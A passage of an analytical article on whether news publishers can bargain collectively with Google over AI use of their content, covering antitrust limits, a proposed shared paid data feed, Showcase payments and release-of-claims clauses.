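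The £5 million in this comparison is based on the untested assumption that Google would pay much more if publishers held out together. If Google could manage well enough with other sources, a joint refusal would bring in very little and signing would be sensible. The *Financial Times* probably has more reason to expect a good price than a newspaper whose stories appear on ten other sites.

Publishers can also coordinate with each other, but in the United States an agreement to withhold articles from Google could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Madhav Chinnappa, who managed publisher partnerships at Google for 13 years, told Ponsford that publishers should block crawlers and sell access together through a shared, paid data feed. The feed would let them track how AI companies used their work without relying on those companies' figures. The scheme would need careful legal design, and it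 works better against OpenAI's crawlers than against Googlebot, which publishers still need for search.

### Would a signed deal supply the missing agreement?

A publisher that signs with Google has an agreement, even if the terms were take-it-or-leave-it, but not necessarily the exchange of content for search traffic that Penske needed. The reported British deals exchange content for money, and the British regulator now forbids Google from requiring publishers to accept AI uses to appear in search. A contract with no terms about search would not prove that Google had used search to get the content.

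Google's Showcase payments are a more promising basis for a claim. If Google told a publisher that the payments would continue only if it granted AI rights, that would be a condition, which the publisher would accept by signing. But the publisher would have to show that Google's market power had forced it to sign, which is harder to show when it stands to lose a subsidy rather than its readers. Google would also point to these payments to counter the complaint that it takes content for free.

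The clauses against suing are another obstacle. American courts usually enforce a release of claims over past antitrust violations, but generally not over future ones. An American publisher that signed similar terms could therefore lose its claims for the years before Google paid it, and keep only those for the years when Google was paying. Publishers that refused to sign would keep their old claims, but they could not use another publisher's contract to show that Google had made an agreement with them.
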